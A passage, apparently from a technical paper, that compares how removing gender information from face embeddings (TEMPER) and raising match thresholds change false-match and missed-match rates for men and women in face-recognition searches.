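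Who benefits depends on whose photos are in the database. If a most-wanted list consists mainly of men, a system that uses gender is more likely to misidentify an innocent man than an innocent woman. With 1,000 men on the list and the thresholds from the IJB-C test, an innocent man would falsely match 1.5 of them on average before gender information is removed and 0.9 afterward. An innocent woman would falsely match at most about 0.3 before and roughly 1 afterward. Real searches need stricter thresholds, but the example shows how removal could make the risk more equal partly by raising it for women.

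Raising the threshold for everyone would also reduce false matches, probably while missing fewer same-person pairs than TEMPER does. Dhar and colleagues found that untreated ArcFace embeddings missed about 4% of women's same-person pairs at a threshold that gave women an FMR of $10^{-3}$. TEMPER missed 7.8% at nearly the same FMR. The comparison is approximate because the two tests used different ArcFace networks. With the stricter threshold, men would still have fewer false matches than women, but probably neither gender would have noticeably more false matches or missed matches than with TEMPER.
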